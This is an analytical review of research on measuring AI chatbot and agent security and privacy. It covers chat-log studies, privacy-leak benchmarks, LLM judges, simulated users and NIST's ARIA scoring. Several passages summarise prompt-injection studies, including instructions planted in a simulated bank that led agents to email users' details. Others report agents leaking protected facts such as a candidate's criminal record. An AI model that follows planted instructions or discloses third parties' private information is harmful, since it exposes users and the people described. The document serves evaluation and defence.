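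In a test on 500 hand-labelled prompts, the models found 86% of the 74 relevant ones, and 98% of the prompts they selected were relevant. The 98% may not hold for the full collection, where relevant prompts are much rarer. The percentages imply one false alarm among the 426 irrelevant prompts. At that rate, 1.7 million prompts would produce about 4,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of the 14,727. The real number is probably lower, because Kim and colleagues used security keywords to find the test prompts, so the irrelevant ones were unusually easy to confuse with relevant ones.

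Another model sorted the prompts into nine categories, sometimes placing a prompt in more than one. The largest were network and system security (4,847 prompts) and application and data security (4,552), and the smallest were platform rules and bans (377) and online harassment (336). Two researchers then read 50 prompts from each category. A third of these 450 asked for general knowledge, and many of those looked like exam questions. About 12% asked for help with protection, such as "Is Temu the shopping app safe?", and 7% asked for help with attacks or with getting around controls. These shares don't apply to all 14,727 prompts, because a harassment prompt was about 14 times as likely to be in the sample as one about network security.

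Kim and colleagues measured the quality of answers using 270 prompts that asked for advice, 30 per category. They gave each prompt to five models ten times. Two AI models drafted a checklist for each prompt, and two researchers edited the checklists. Three models scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average score | Questions with an average of 7 or more | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
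| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The three scorers were the top three models in the table. Two of them gave their own answers the highest average, so the small differences at the top mean little. All three put Llama 4 last by a clear margin. It still had high consistency, which a model can achieve by giving much the same poor answer every time.

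Whether inconsistency harms users is less clear. Claude gave two highly rated answers about HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers often mark with a padlock. One said HTTPS guarantees encryption and confirms the site's domain name, and the other said it guarantees only encryption. Kim and colleagues count this as a contradiction that might confuse people. But both warned that the padlock doesn't make a site trustworthy, which is what the user needed to know. No users read the answers in the study, so it can't show what users would have done.

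Earlier tests of security advice used misconceptions and common questions that experts had selected. An expert might ask whether HTTPS shows that a website is honest. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user had already assumed that it did, writing "that means is its safe right so nothing to worry about." A model has to detect and correct this false assumption. Users also write in shorthand, and Llama 4 once interpreted "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline. A carefully worded expert question would probably not have revealed that mistake.

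Questions written by experts are still necessary, because people don't ask about dangers they haven't heard of. The owner of the email assistant won't ask how to prevent an indirect prompt injection if they don't know such attacks exist. Experts can also choose questions with well-established answers, which makes scoring easier.

### Why people's accounts and their chats differ

Surveys depend on people knowing how they use chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared people's own accounts with about 140,000 prompts that 52 of them had donated. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked for judgements or decisions on personal questions, and were often surprised by an analysis of their own chats. People may also not realise that information they share is sensitive. Grosse and Ebert give the example of someone who asks what to do about their depression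 and doesn't think of this as sharing health data. In their survey, 37% of free-time users said they didn't use chatbots with sensitive information, a figure that is probably too high.

People also like to appear careful, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that users over-report secure behaviour. Leaving privacy out of the recruitment advertisement helps avoid attracting only people who worry about it, but participants discover the subject once the questions begin. In HAT-Lab, people's confidence that they could spot problems had no visible relation to whether they reported any.

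*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that US ChatGPT users reported much less sexual roleplay, creative work and software development than studies of chat records had found. Embarrassment could explain why users underreported roleplay, but it is unlikely to explain the gap in software development, so the people surveyed probably also differed from those in the chat records.

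The same survey found that 47% of respondents used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 27% for mental health support, despite their reservations about privacy. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *The privacy paradox of LLMs*, where 20 interviews and a survey of 204 people showed strong concern about leaks, but people kept using the models because they were useful. This may be rational, since someone can dislike a risk and still take it when the other options are worse. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), for example, people who used chatbots for mental health support saw them as a more affordable and accessible alternative to therapy. Respondents can also express concern in a survey without having to give up the benefit.

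Chat records contain a lot of private material. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found health disclosures in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1,242,109 messages. These figures should not be compared with the 70% of Gumusel and colleagues' participants who hesitated to share medical information, because the chats came from other people, including many in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The chat figures are also percentages of conversations or messages rather than of people, so a few talkative users can account for much of the total. The second study's definition of personal information also includes jobs and hobbies. Testing whether concern changes behaviour would require both a survey and chat records from the same people.

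### Whose chats researchers can study

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat users were probably more interested in technology than most people. Not needing an account may have made some users more open, while agreeing to share their chats may have made others more careful. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate the collection compared with a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot logs.

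*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that more than 200,000 of the 3.2 million WildChat transcripts came from somebody running an automated agent on the free service. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes of repetitive, automated requests late in the collection period and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. Counting people is difficult because WildChat identifies them only by a scrambled version of their internet address. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts about 2.6 million users, an average of 1.2 conversations each, but many of these may be the same people returning from different addresses.

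The public version also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which reduced it from about 4.8 million conversations to 3.2 million, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). The removed conversations probably included many attempts to obtain forbidden material. The 7% share of harmful requests in Kim and colleagues' sample is therefore a poor measure of how common jailbreaking is, and isn't comparable with Grosse and Ebert's 25.5%.

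Researchers can instead ask a known group of people to donate their chat histories, but donors may be unusual too. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who disclosed more about themselves to the companion service Character.AI were more likely to donate their chats, so a simple average of the donated chats would overstate how much users reveal. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that ChatGPT users who agreed to a further donation had about as many conversations per day as those who declined (medians of 0.252 and 0.259). Similar amounts of use don't rule out the possibility that people with embarrassing chat histories were more likely to decline.

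Studying private chats also creates a privacy risk. Removing names may not be enough, because the details in a long conversation can identify its author. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published for research. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works and in some cases identified the person interviewed. Scientists are easier to trace than most people because they publish their work, so the same share of ordinary chats might not be identifiable. Ordinary chats can also contain other people's private information. For example, an employee who pastes in a customer's complaint can't consent to sharing the customer's details, only their own words.

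Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing counts and rewritten examples instead of full conversations, but this makes the results harder for others to check and gives testers less realistic material.

### From real chats to test cases

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) turned real ChatGPT conversations into tests at OpenAI. They used chats from people who had allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details. They cut off each conversation before one of the chatbot's replies, had an unreleased model write that reply, and used another model to check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates.

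When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble in the past. The predicted rates could still be badly wrong. In the worst case, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a kind of misbehaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Predictions based on the public WildChat dataset were weaker but still informative, so researchers outside the company can use a version of the method.

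This approach works for misbehaviour that arises in ordinary chats but is less suited to indirect injections. The main tests left out conversations with attached files and all use of OpenAI's coding agent, two obvious ways for a stranger's text to reach a model. Testers who want realistic injection cases would have to add the attacks to ordinary requests themselves.

In some of Kim and colleagues' prompts, users paste in a scam email and ask for a reply that will waste the scammer's time. That request would make a good user task for a test, with an injection hidden in the scam email. Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests another case, in which someone at work loads an outside document into a chatbot that can also open their calendar. Testers could also use interviews to find users' mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that telling a chatbot to forget a session deletes it.

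Records of use can also show how much weight each case should get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injections succeed against the email assistant 2% of the time when it summarises ordinary mail and 20% of the time when it answers suspicious mail. A benchmark with equal numbers of both would give a success rate of 11%. If only one task in 100 involves suspicious mail, weighting by tasks gives about 2.2%. But suspicious mail is also more likely to contain an attack. If it is 50 times as likely, it accounts for about a third of all attacks, and the success rate across the attacks users meet is about 8%. Chat records could supply the share of tasks, but the factor of 50 would have to come from scans of real mail.

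## Privacy tests and models used in place of people

A program can score an attack on the email assistant by checking whether a message reached the attacker's address. A privacy leak is harder to score because the same message can be proper or harmful depending on who receives it. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data, which patients expect to share with their doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. Testers therefore need to know what people expect in each situation, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask another model. Researchers now use models to decide what is private, to judge whether an agent leaked it, and to play the users.

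### When sharing becomes a leak

Most of these tests rely on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five features that describe any act of sharing: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it.

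Suppose the email assistant's owner has a letter from a clinic that names her diagnosis. She asks the assistant to email a specialist she is about to see and to tell her manager that she will miss Tuesday's meeting. The assistant mentions the diagnosis in both emails.

| Feature | Email to the specialist | Email to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for its owner | The assistant, for its owner |
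| Recipient | A doctor | An employer |
| Subject | The owner | The owner |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | To explain an absence |
| Result | Proper | A leak |

A program that searched for the name of the diagnosis would treat the two emails alike. The email to the manager would be fine if just one feature changed, for example if it mentioned only "a medical appointment" or if the owner had agreed to keep her manager informed about her treatment. An assistant that withheld the diagnosis from the specialist would keep it secret but fail at its task.

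Some benchmarks leave out most of this. According to *PrivacyFlow*, the web-agent test AgentDAM puts sensitive details in the agent's instructions and counts any use of them as a leak, no matter who receives them. Under that rule, the email to the specialist would also count as a leak.

### Extraction, leakage during a task, and inference

Private information can escape from an AI system in three ways, which need different tests.

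*Training-data extraction* recovers text that a model memorised during training. The victim is someone whose writing was in the training data, who may never have used the product. Testers must compare the model's output with the original text to confirm an extraction.

*Leakage during a task* involves information that an agent reads while it works, such as the clinic's letter. It can happen with or without an attacker. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, planted instructions in AgentDojo's simulated bank that told the agent to email the user's details to a stranger. The attacks typically succeeded about 20% of the time on the models of that period. Five of the six models never leaked the password when it was the only detail requested, but four of the six leaked it at least once when it was requested along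 with two other details.

*Inference* means working out a fact that nobody stated. For example, Li used models to link interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. A scan for names or forbidden words would miss such a fact because no sentence contains it.

Protecting against one of these may not protect against the others. Deleting the clinic's letter from the mailbox stops the assistant from forwarding it, but does not affect a model that has already memorised it.

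### A leakage test from start to finish

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests agents for leakage during ordinary work, with no attacker. Software builds each test case in several steps.

GPT-5.4 takes a privacy case, either from an earlier benchmark or based on a privacy law, and writes a "contract" that lists the people involved, the task, the facts the agent may share and the facts it must protect. In one contract, a recruiting coordinator called Maya asks her agent to email a manager, Ethan, about where each job candidate stands. The agent may mention the candidates' experience and references, but not that one candidate, Julian, disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour during screening.

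The protected fact then has to pass several checks. It must belong to one of 39 types on a fixed list. The model plays three people: one who wants as little sharing as possible, one who accepts necessary sharing, and one who rarely objects. It answers three times as each person, and the fact stays in the contract only if all three object to sharing it. The model also checks that a privacy law or regulation forbids the disclosure and that the agent can finish the task without it.

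Next, the software fills simulated applications, such as Gmail and Google Docs, with invented documents. It puts the secret beside information that the agent needs, so the agent will normally read both. It also rewrites the user's request to make the agent more likely to overshare, without having the user ask for the secret. Maya now asks the agent to use "the source wording for any candidate-specific context that affects where someone stands".

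A trial agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol attempts every task, and the benchmark keeps only the tasks on which that agent leaks. This left 936 tasks based on 212 contracts. The agent being tested never sees the contract. When it finishes, GPT-5.4 acts as judge and must identify what leaked, where it went, and at which step.

In this case, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra put Julian's criminal record in the email to Ethan. That looks like a serious mistake, but Maya may have asked for this information without meaning to, because a pending background check arguably affects where a candidate stands. A human assistant might also have included it, so it would be useful to have people do the same tasks and see how often they overshare.

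Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents, each combining a model with software that lets it use tools. These are eight of them.

| Model | Agent software | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
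| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the agents that leaked less weren't simply doing less work. The software around the model also mattered, since the share of tasks on which Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

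The percentages can't show how often agents leak in ordinary use, because every task was one on which a trial agent had already leaked. This selection may also have disadvantaged agents similar to the trial agent, such as those built on OpenAI's models or on OpenClaw.

The leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of the tasks. If every run of every task had carried the same 32.5% chance of a leak, that figure would have been 86%. The margin of error is probably wider than the published three percentage points, because tasks from the same contract share documents and secrets. Each contract produced more than four tasks on average, and if all the tasks from one contract behaved alike, the margin would be about six points.

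The agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Some of that difference may come from how the contracts labelled information. Guo and colleagues had a person check the contracts for 50 tasks, and the person agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels. One disagreement was about whether hotel staff should know a guest's preferences, because the person thought this could improve the service. Personal preferences, which the agents leaked most, may therefore also be the information people least mind agents sharing.

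In the same check, the judge agreed with the person on 46 of the 50 tasks. But the labels in the contracts matter more, and those came from GPT-5.4. The model gave nine answers while posing as three imaginary people, so a blind spot in it could affect all nine.

### People as the judges of a leak

For *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people on Prolific did this labelling. They read short scenarios, each with two possible agent responses, and marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed. Two people agreed on whether a response leaked something 78.4% of the time. With that much disagreement, a leak rate partly depends on whose labels the test uses.

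Counting omissions as well as leaks changes which models look best. With ordinary instructions, the small model GPT-5.4-mini leaked in 28.1% of responses and Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1%, so a test that counted only leaks would rank Opus lower. But GPT-5.4-mini left out something relevant in 36.8% of responses, against 10.8% for Opus, and Opus gave more responses with neither fault (57.9% against 44.9%). Instructions that stressed privacy cut Opus's leaks to 22.8% but raised its omissions to 16.5%. GPT-5.5 did best with those instructions, with leaks in 14.5% of responses and neither fault in 70.7%. These scenarios also included only cases where models had leaked before.

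Tamber and colleagues still used models to score most responses, but gave these model judges people's labels and explanations for other responses to the same scenario. This raised agreement between the judges from 0.47 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that rise may come from giving all the judges the same annotations. In a smaller test, people's annotations of one other response raised the judges' agreement with the researchers' own careful labels only from 0.45 to 0.54. The majority vote of the Prolific annotators scored 0.62.

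### Privacy harms outside the tests

To find harms that experts might not think of, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 as describing harm or distress caused by AI. The privacy complaints included companies training on people's data, people entering someone else's details into an AI system, and monitoring at work. Posts about privacy and security breaches by agents became more common over the period.

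A test like AgentCIScope would score none of the first three. It counts a leak when an agent sends a protected fact to a forbidden recipient in the scenario, and the company that runs the model isn't one of the recipients. When a friend pastes someone's messages into a chatbot, the information has already gone somewhere that person didn't expect, even if the chatbot's reply is harmless. An agent that reports on employees for their employer may be doing what its user asked. The benchmark therefore covers only part of contextual integrity, which applies to all three cases because in each one information reaches someone, or serves a purpose, that the person it describes may not have accepted.

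Leak rates also don't measure how much each leak matters. A task counts as a failure whether the agent reveals a seat preference or a criminal record, though only the criminal record is likely to lose someone a job.

Reddit posts are better for finding kinds of harm than for counting victims. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and some posts express fears about things that haven't happened. In a check of 100 posts, 15 of the 50 that the model had selected weren't about harm from AI, and it had wrongly rejected about one of the other 50. At those rates, the 575,000 selected posts would include about 170,000 irrelevant ones, and the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant ones. Rowe and colleagues expected later steps to remove some of the irrelevant posts.

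### How 677 people and 13 models rated the same texts

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, tested whether models' judgements of what is private match people's. They took 250 texts from ten public collections, including company emails, product reviews, tweets and posts about mental health. For seven of the collections, they trained a small model to guess the author's identity or gender from the text, then chose texts for which this ranged from hard to easy.

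Meisenbacher and colleagues recruited 677 people from 45 countries, who each rated 20 texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). About 54 people rated each text. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 rated every text five times on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Comparison | Agreement |
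|---|---|
| All 677 people | 0.39 |
| Two people, on average | 0.54 |
| All 13 models | 0.58 |
| The seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that are not open | 0.84 |
| The two smallest models | 0.13 |

Ratings from most of the larger models agreed strongly with the average human rating of each text. They agreed much less with individual people's ratings, about as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models can capture a general view of privacy but not the views of different individuals. The model ratings were also much cheaper, at less than $20 for 16,250, compared with £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings.

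The strong match with the average is less impressive than it looks, because averaging 54 ratings cancels out individual quirks. Most people would also agree with the average better than with one another. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, and two people's ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, then one person's ratings have a correlation of about √*ρ* with the average of a large group. Using the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 as *ρ* gives roughly 0.73, though this is only approximate because alpha is not quite a correlation. The fair test would be whether a model matches the average better than one person matches the average of the others.

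An overall average can also hide errors that cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the texts 2.5 on average, close to the human average of 2.4. But it rated posts from a mental health forum 4.3, compared with 3.2 from people, and tweets 1.1, compared with 1.6 from people.

Raters disagreed partly because they used different criteria. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others judged by topic and treated any post about mental health as private. The instructions also didn't say who would receive the text. Under contextual integrity, "How private is this text?" is incomplete without a recipient, so raters who imagined different readers could reasonably give different answers.

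### What an average does to a minority

The next example uses invented numbers. An assistant decides whether to mention three facts about its owner to a colleague. Of 100 owners, 80 belong to group A and 20 to group B, and everyone in a group gives the same rating.

| Fact | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home town | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Religion | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
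| Salary | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A model that rated the facts 2.0, 1.8 and 4.0 would match the average exactly. An assistant that used these ratings to withhold anything rated 3 or higher would reveal the religion of everyone in group B, whose members might fear discrimination. It would still make the right decision in 280 of 300 cases, or 93%, but all 20 mistakes would affect group B, making a third of the decisions about that group wrong. Reporting the error rate for each group would reveal the problem, but only if the testers had recruited enough people from group B and knew which groups to compare.

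The groups in Meisenbacher and colleagues' study were much closer than this. Average ratings across all texts ranged from 2.2 to 2.4 by continent. The gap was wider for the mental health forum, where the average was 3.5 among North Americans and 3.0 among Africans. Most of the disagreement was between people in the same group, so giving a model someone's nationality or age probably wouldn't help it much in predicting what that person considers private.

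### Simulated users and SP-ABCBench

Some researchers go further and use models in place of study participants. In a poster in USENIX's *SOUPS 2025 Poster Session* (2025), Asadi and colleagues proposed using models as "crash dummies" for security and privacy testing. They wrote descriptions of 128 imaginary people, including attackers and ordinary users, for a model to play.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this idea by having models repeat studies with known human results. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, has 30 tests drawn from 15 published studies. Four tests cover *attitudes*, such as how worried people say they are about data collection. Eleven cover *behaviour*, such as whether people reveal more about themselves on a casual web page than on a formal one. Fifteen cover *coherence*, the relationships between answers,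 such as whether people who worry more also see more risk.

For each test, the model plays as many imaginary participants as the original study had, with matching ages, education and incomes. Software scores the combined results from 0 to 100, using a different formula for each kind of test:

attitude score = 100 × (1 − |*d*| / 2)

coherence score = 100 × (1 − |simulated − published| / 0.5)

behaviour score = 100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × ln *r* / ln 100) if *r* is above 1, and 50 × *r* otherwise

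Here *d* is the gap between the simulated and real averages, in standard deviations, and *r* is the ratio of the behaviour's rate in one condition to its rate in the other. The coherence formula is for correlations, and tests of differences between demographic groups use a similar formula. Scores stay between 0 and 100.

These are the overall scores when the model was given only the participants' demographic details. Li and colleagues report seven of the twelve scores in their text, and the other five (marked with an asterisk) are calculated from the averages they report for groups of models.

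| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.6 | GPT-5 Mini* | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.0 | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 59.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano* | 60.8 | Llama 4 Maverick | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash* | 60.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60.0 | Qwen3-Next-80B* | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano* | 59.8 | GPT-4.1 | 50.4 |

Larger models were often worse than smaller ones from the same family. Li and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be too rational to imitate people who decide quickly and with little attention. That could be true, but most of the models' scores are too close to rank them reliably. The ten models between the highest and lowest are within six points of one another, and scores on individual tests varied widely.

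| Kind of test | Average, all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 65.9 | GPT-4.1 Nano (78.6) |
| Behaviour | 56.1 | Gemini 3.0 Flash (67.1) |
| Coherence | 59.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (70.3) |

An attitude score of 65.9 means that the averages for simulated and real users differ by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a survey. A survey of simulated users could easily make an unpopular feature look acceptable.

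The behaviour scores are harder to interpret because the formula doesn't include the size of the real effect. If 70% of real people revealed something on the casual page and 50% did on the formal one, a simulation that matched both figures exactly would have a ratio of 1.4 and score only 54. A simulation with rates of 70% and 1% would score 96, even though it greatly exaggerated the effect. Li and colleagues present behaviour scores above 95 as high alignment, but such a score requires a ratio above 60. The average of 56.1 therefore doesn't show that the models simulated behaviour badly. A score below 50 is more informative, because it means the simulated effect went the wrong way.

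The description given to the model also affected the results, and the best description depended on the test. In one test, people could give real or fake information to a website that either did or didn't link to its privacy policy. When the descriptions covered only general attitudes to privacy, almost every simulated participant gave fake information with or without the link. When the descriptions fitted the situation, all 100 gave fake information without the link but only 21 did with it, which resembled the effect in real people. But the same approach worked badly for a question about shredding personal documents, where 754 of 759 simulated participants chose the highest answer. Li and colleagues could identify the better description because they had the human results, which a company testing a new product wouldn't have.

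### Newer models and particular people

The closest results for newer models come from *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), which set a harder task. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) distinguishes simulating a general population, as SP-ABCBench does, from simulating particular individuals. *PrivacySIM* simulated individuals. It had nine models predict how each of 1,000 real participants from five studies of AI and privacy answered questions about sharing data.

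The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of the answers correctly when given the person's experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy. Random guessing would get about 23%. But the model got 36.3% with no information about the person, so most of its accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer. Using a larger model or more reasoning made almost no difference. The models were least accurate for people with a lot of AI experience, perhaps because they associated frequent use with willingness to share data.

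### Where simulation might help

Simulated users can try a product before it is built, at almost no cost and without anyone being harmed. Li and colleagues think current methods may be good enough to suggest concerns and possible failures for experts to consider, since a bad suggestion at that stage wastes only the time it takes to reject it. They advise against using simulations to estimate how many people will adopt a feature or how large an effect will be.

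They also warn that simulated people often apply security rules more strictly than real people do, which could make a dangerous product look safe. In the earlier email example, people stopped 10% of compromises and the expected loss was $900 a year. If simulated owners stopped 50%, the company would expect to lose only $500 a year and might decide that the assistant didn't need a better warning.

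Models may also do well on old studies by recalling published results. Li and colleagues chose studies that other researchers had widely cited or repeated, so accounts of the findings are probably in the models' training data. A model could therefore reproduce a famous result without being able to predict a new one. The modest scores suggest that models don't simply reproduce the findings, but recall could still explain the tests where they did well. Recall is a less likely explanation for Flemings and Annavaram's results, because their studies date from 2025 and 2026.

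Even a model that had never seen the old studies might fail on new attacks. SP-ABCBench covers mostly American participants making a single decision, such as whether to answer a sensitive question. Noticing that an agent has quietly added a second recipient to an email takes sustained attention over a long task, which no classic study measured. The best test would be to publish a simulation's predictions for a new attack before running the experiment with people.

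Until somebody does this, it is hard to know how much money simulation saves. Suppose a company has ten designs for a warning and needs 147 people to test each, as in the earlier calculation for HAT-Lab. At HAT-Lab's pay of €9 an hour, half-hour sessions for all ten would cost about €6,600. If the company first used simulated users to eliminate seven designs, testing the other three would cost about €2,000. But if the simulation ranked the designs no better than chance, it would have a 70% chance of eliminating the best one.

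## Evaluations that combine model tests, red teaming and use by ordinary people

Few studies measure more than one factor in the email assistant's expected loss. One way to avoid combining results from unrelated studies is to run several kinds of test on the same application. NIST did this in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which tested chatbots with scripted prompts, deliberate attacks and use by ordinary people. The pilot shows that such an evaluation is feasible, but its scores depend heavily on the rules for combining them, and only one of its three scenarios has much to do with security or privacy.

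### Three tests of the same chatbots

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application went through all three kinds of test in one or more of these scenarios.

| Scenario | What counts as a failure | What the failure stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Revealing the plot beyond a stated episode, or withholding permitted information | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
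| Meal Planner | Suggesting food that breaks the user's dietary rules | Bias and other risks of personalised answers |
| Pathfinder | Stating false travel information | Confident falsehoods in general |

NIST doesn't use real personal information in its evaluations. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain that a harmless substitute can still show how people try to get information that a chatbot should protect. TV Spoilers uses spoilers as the substitute, but it can't test whether a chatbot shares information only with people allowed to receive it, because a spoiler mostly hurts the person who asked for it, while a leaked diagnosis hurts somebody else.

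In *model testing*, each application received a few fixed prompts: three about television, five about travel or eight about meals. One prompt was a request for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers past a certain episode. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people received an everyday goal, such as planning a trip, and chatted with the application until they felt they had what they needed.

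Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires about their own sessions, and trained annotators labelled the transcripts. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, according to the report's appendices (NIST, November 2025). NIST's published worked examples cover three applications and, according to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), draw on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions.

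The annotators' main security question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. They answered yes in 49 of 267 calibrated annotations (18%) and in 185 of the 630 uncalibrated ones with a clear answer (29%). The two sets may cover different dialogues, so the gap doesn't show that calibration made annotators more lenient. Both figures count withholding permitted information as a violation, as well as revealing prohibited information.

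### How the scores combine

NIST combines the results in a *measurement tree*, which it calls the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). The bottom level holds individual answers, each converted to a 0 to 10 scale, where higher scores mean more risk. Each higher level summarises the one below it, so a reader can trace the overall score back to the questions behind it.

The meal planner labelled Application C had the highest overall score. In its model test, annotators gave it 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 on another item about usefulness. The tree takes the mean:

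(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

No users took part in the model test, so 6.30 is the score for that whole branch. The other two branches average the annotators' score with the testers' own. Red teaming scores 3.39 (from 3.74 and 3.05) and field testing 2.80 (from 3.56 and 2.03). The overall score is the highest branch score, 6.30.

Taking the maximum prevents good results in two tests from hiding a bad one in the third, but it also meant that a few scripted prompts outweighed everything that red teamers and field testers did. A mean of the three branches would have been 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores come from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed faults, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The last two explanations seem plausible from the script. One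 prompt begins "Actually, this is what I meant", which any chatbot would struggle to interpret without an earlier message.

A bigger problem in the television application is that the question about spoilers, the only one that concerned protected information, could not affect the result. Field testers' answers produced scores of 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.0 for spoilers. The tree summarises these five scores by their median, which is 5.00. Because three of the scores are already 5.00, the median would have been the same if every tester had complained of spoilers.

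Using the median instead of the mean also affected the application's overall score. With a mean, the testers' score would fall to 3.33, and the field-testing branch would drop from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming, at 3.55, would then be the highest-scoring branch and set the overall score.

These effects do not make the tree a bad idea, and anyone can find them because NIST published the component scores as well as the total, which few benchmarks do. NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each had a different task. It plans to add measures of uncertainty and to explore weighting.

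### Where annotators and testers disagreed

These are the scores for broken rules. The first, second and fourth rows come from annotators.

| Source | Pathfinder (A) | TV Spoilers (B) | Meal Planner (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, guardrail violations | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Red teaming, guardrail violations | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Red teamers' reports of successful attacks | 1.98 | 3.13 | 1.89 |
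| Field testing, guardrail violations | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
| Field testers' reports of the same kind of failure | 3.33 | 0.0 | 3.33 |

Scores based on the red teamers' reports were lower than those based on the annotators' labels for all three applications. The red teamers may have missed some of their own successes, and the questionnaire included a question about whether it was obvious when an attack had worked. But the two rows come from different questions, and their scales were converted differently, so the size of the gap means little.

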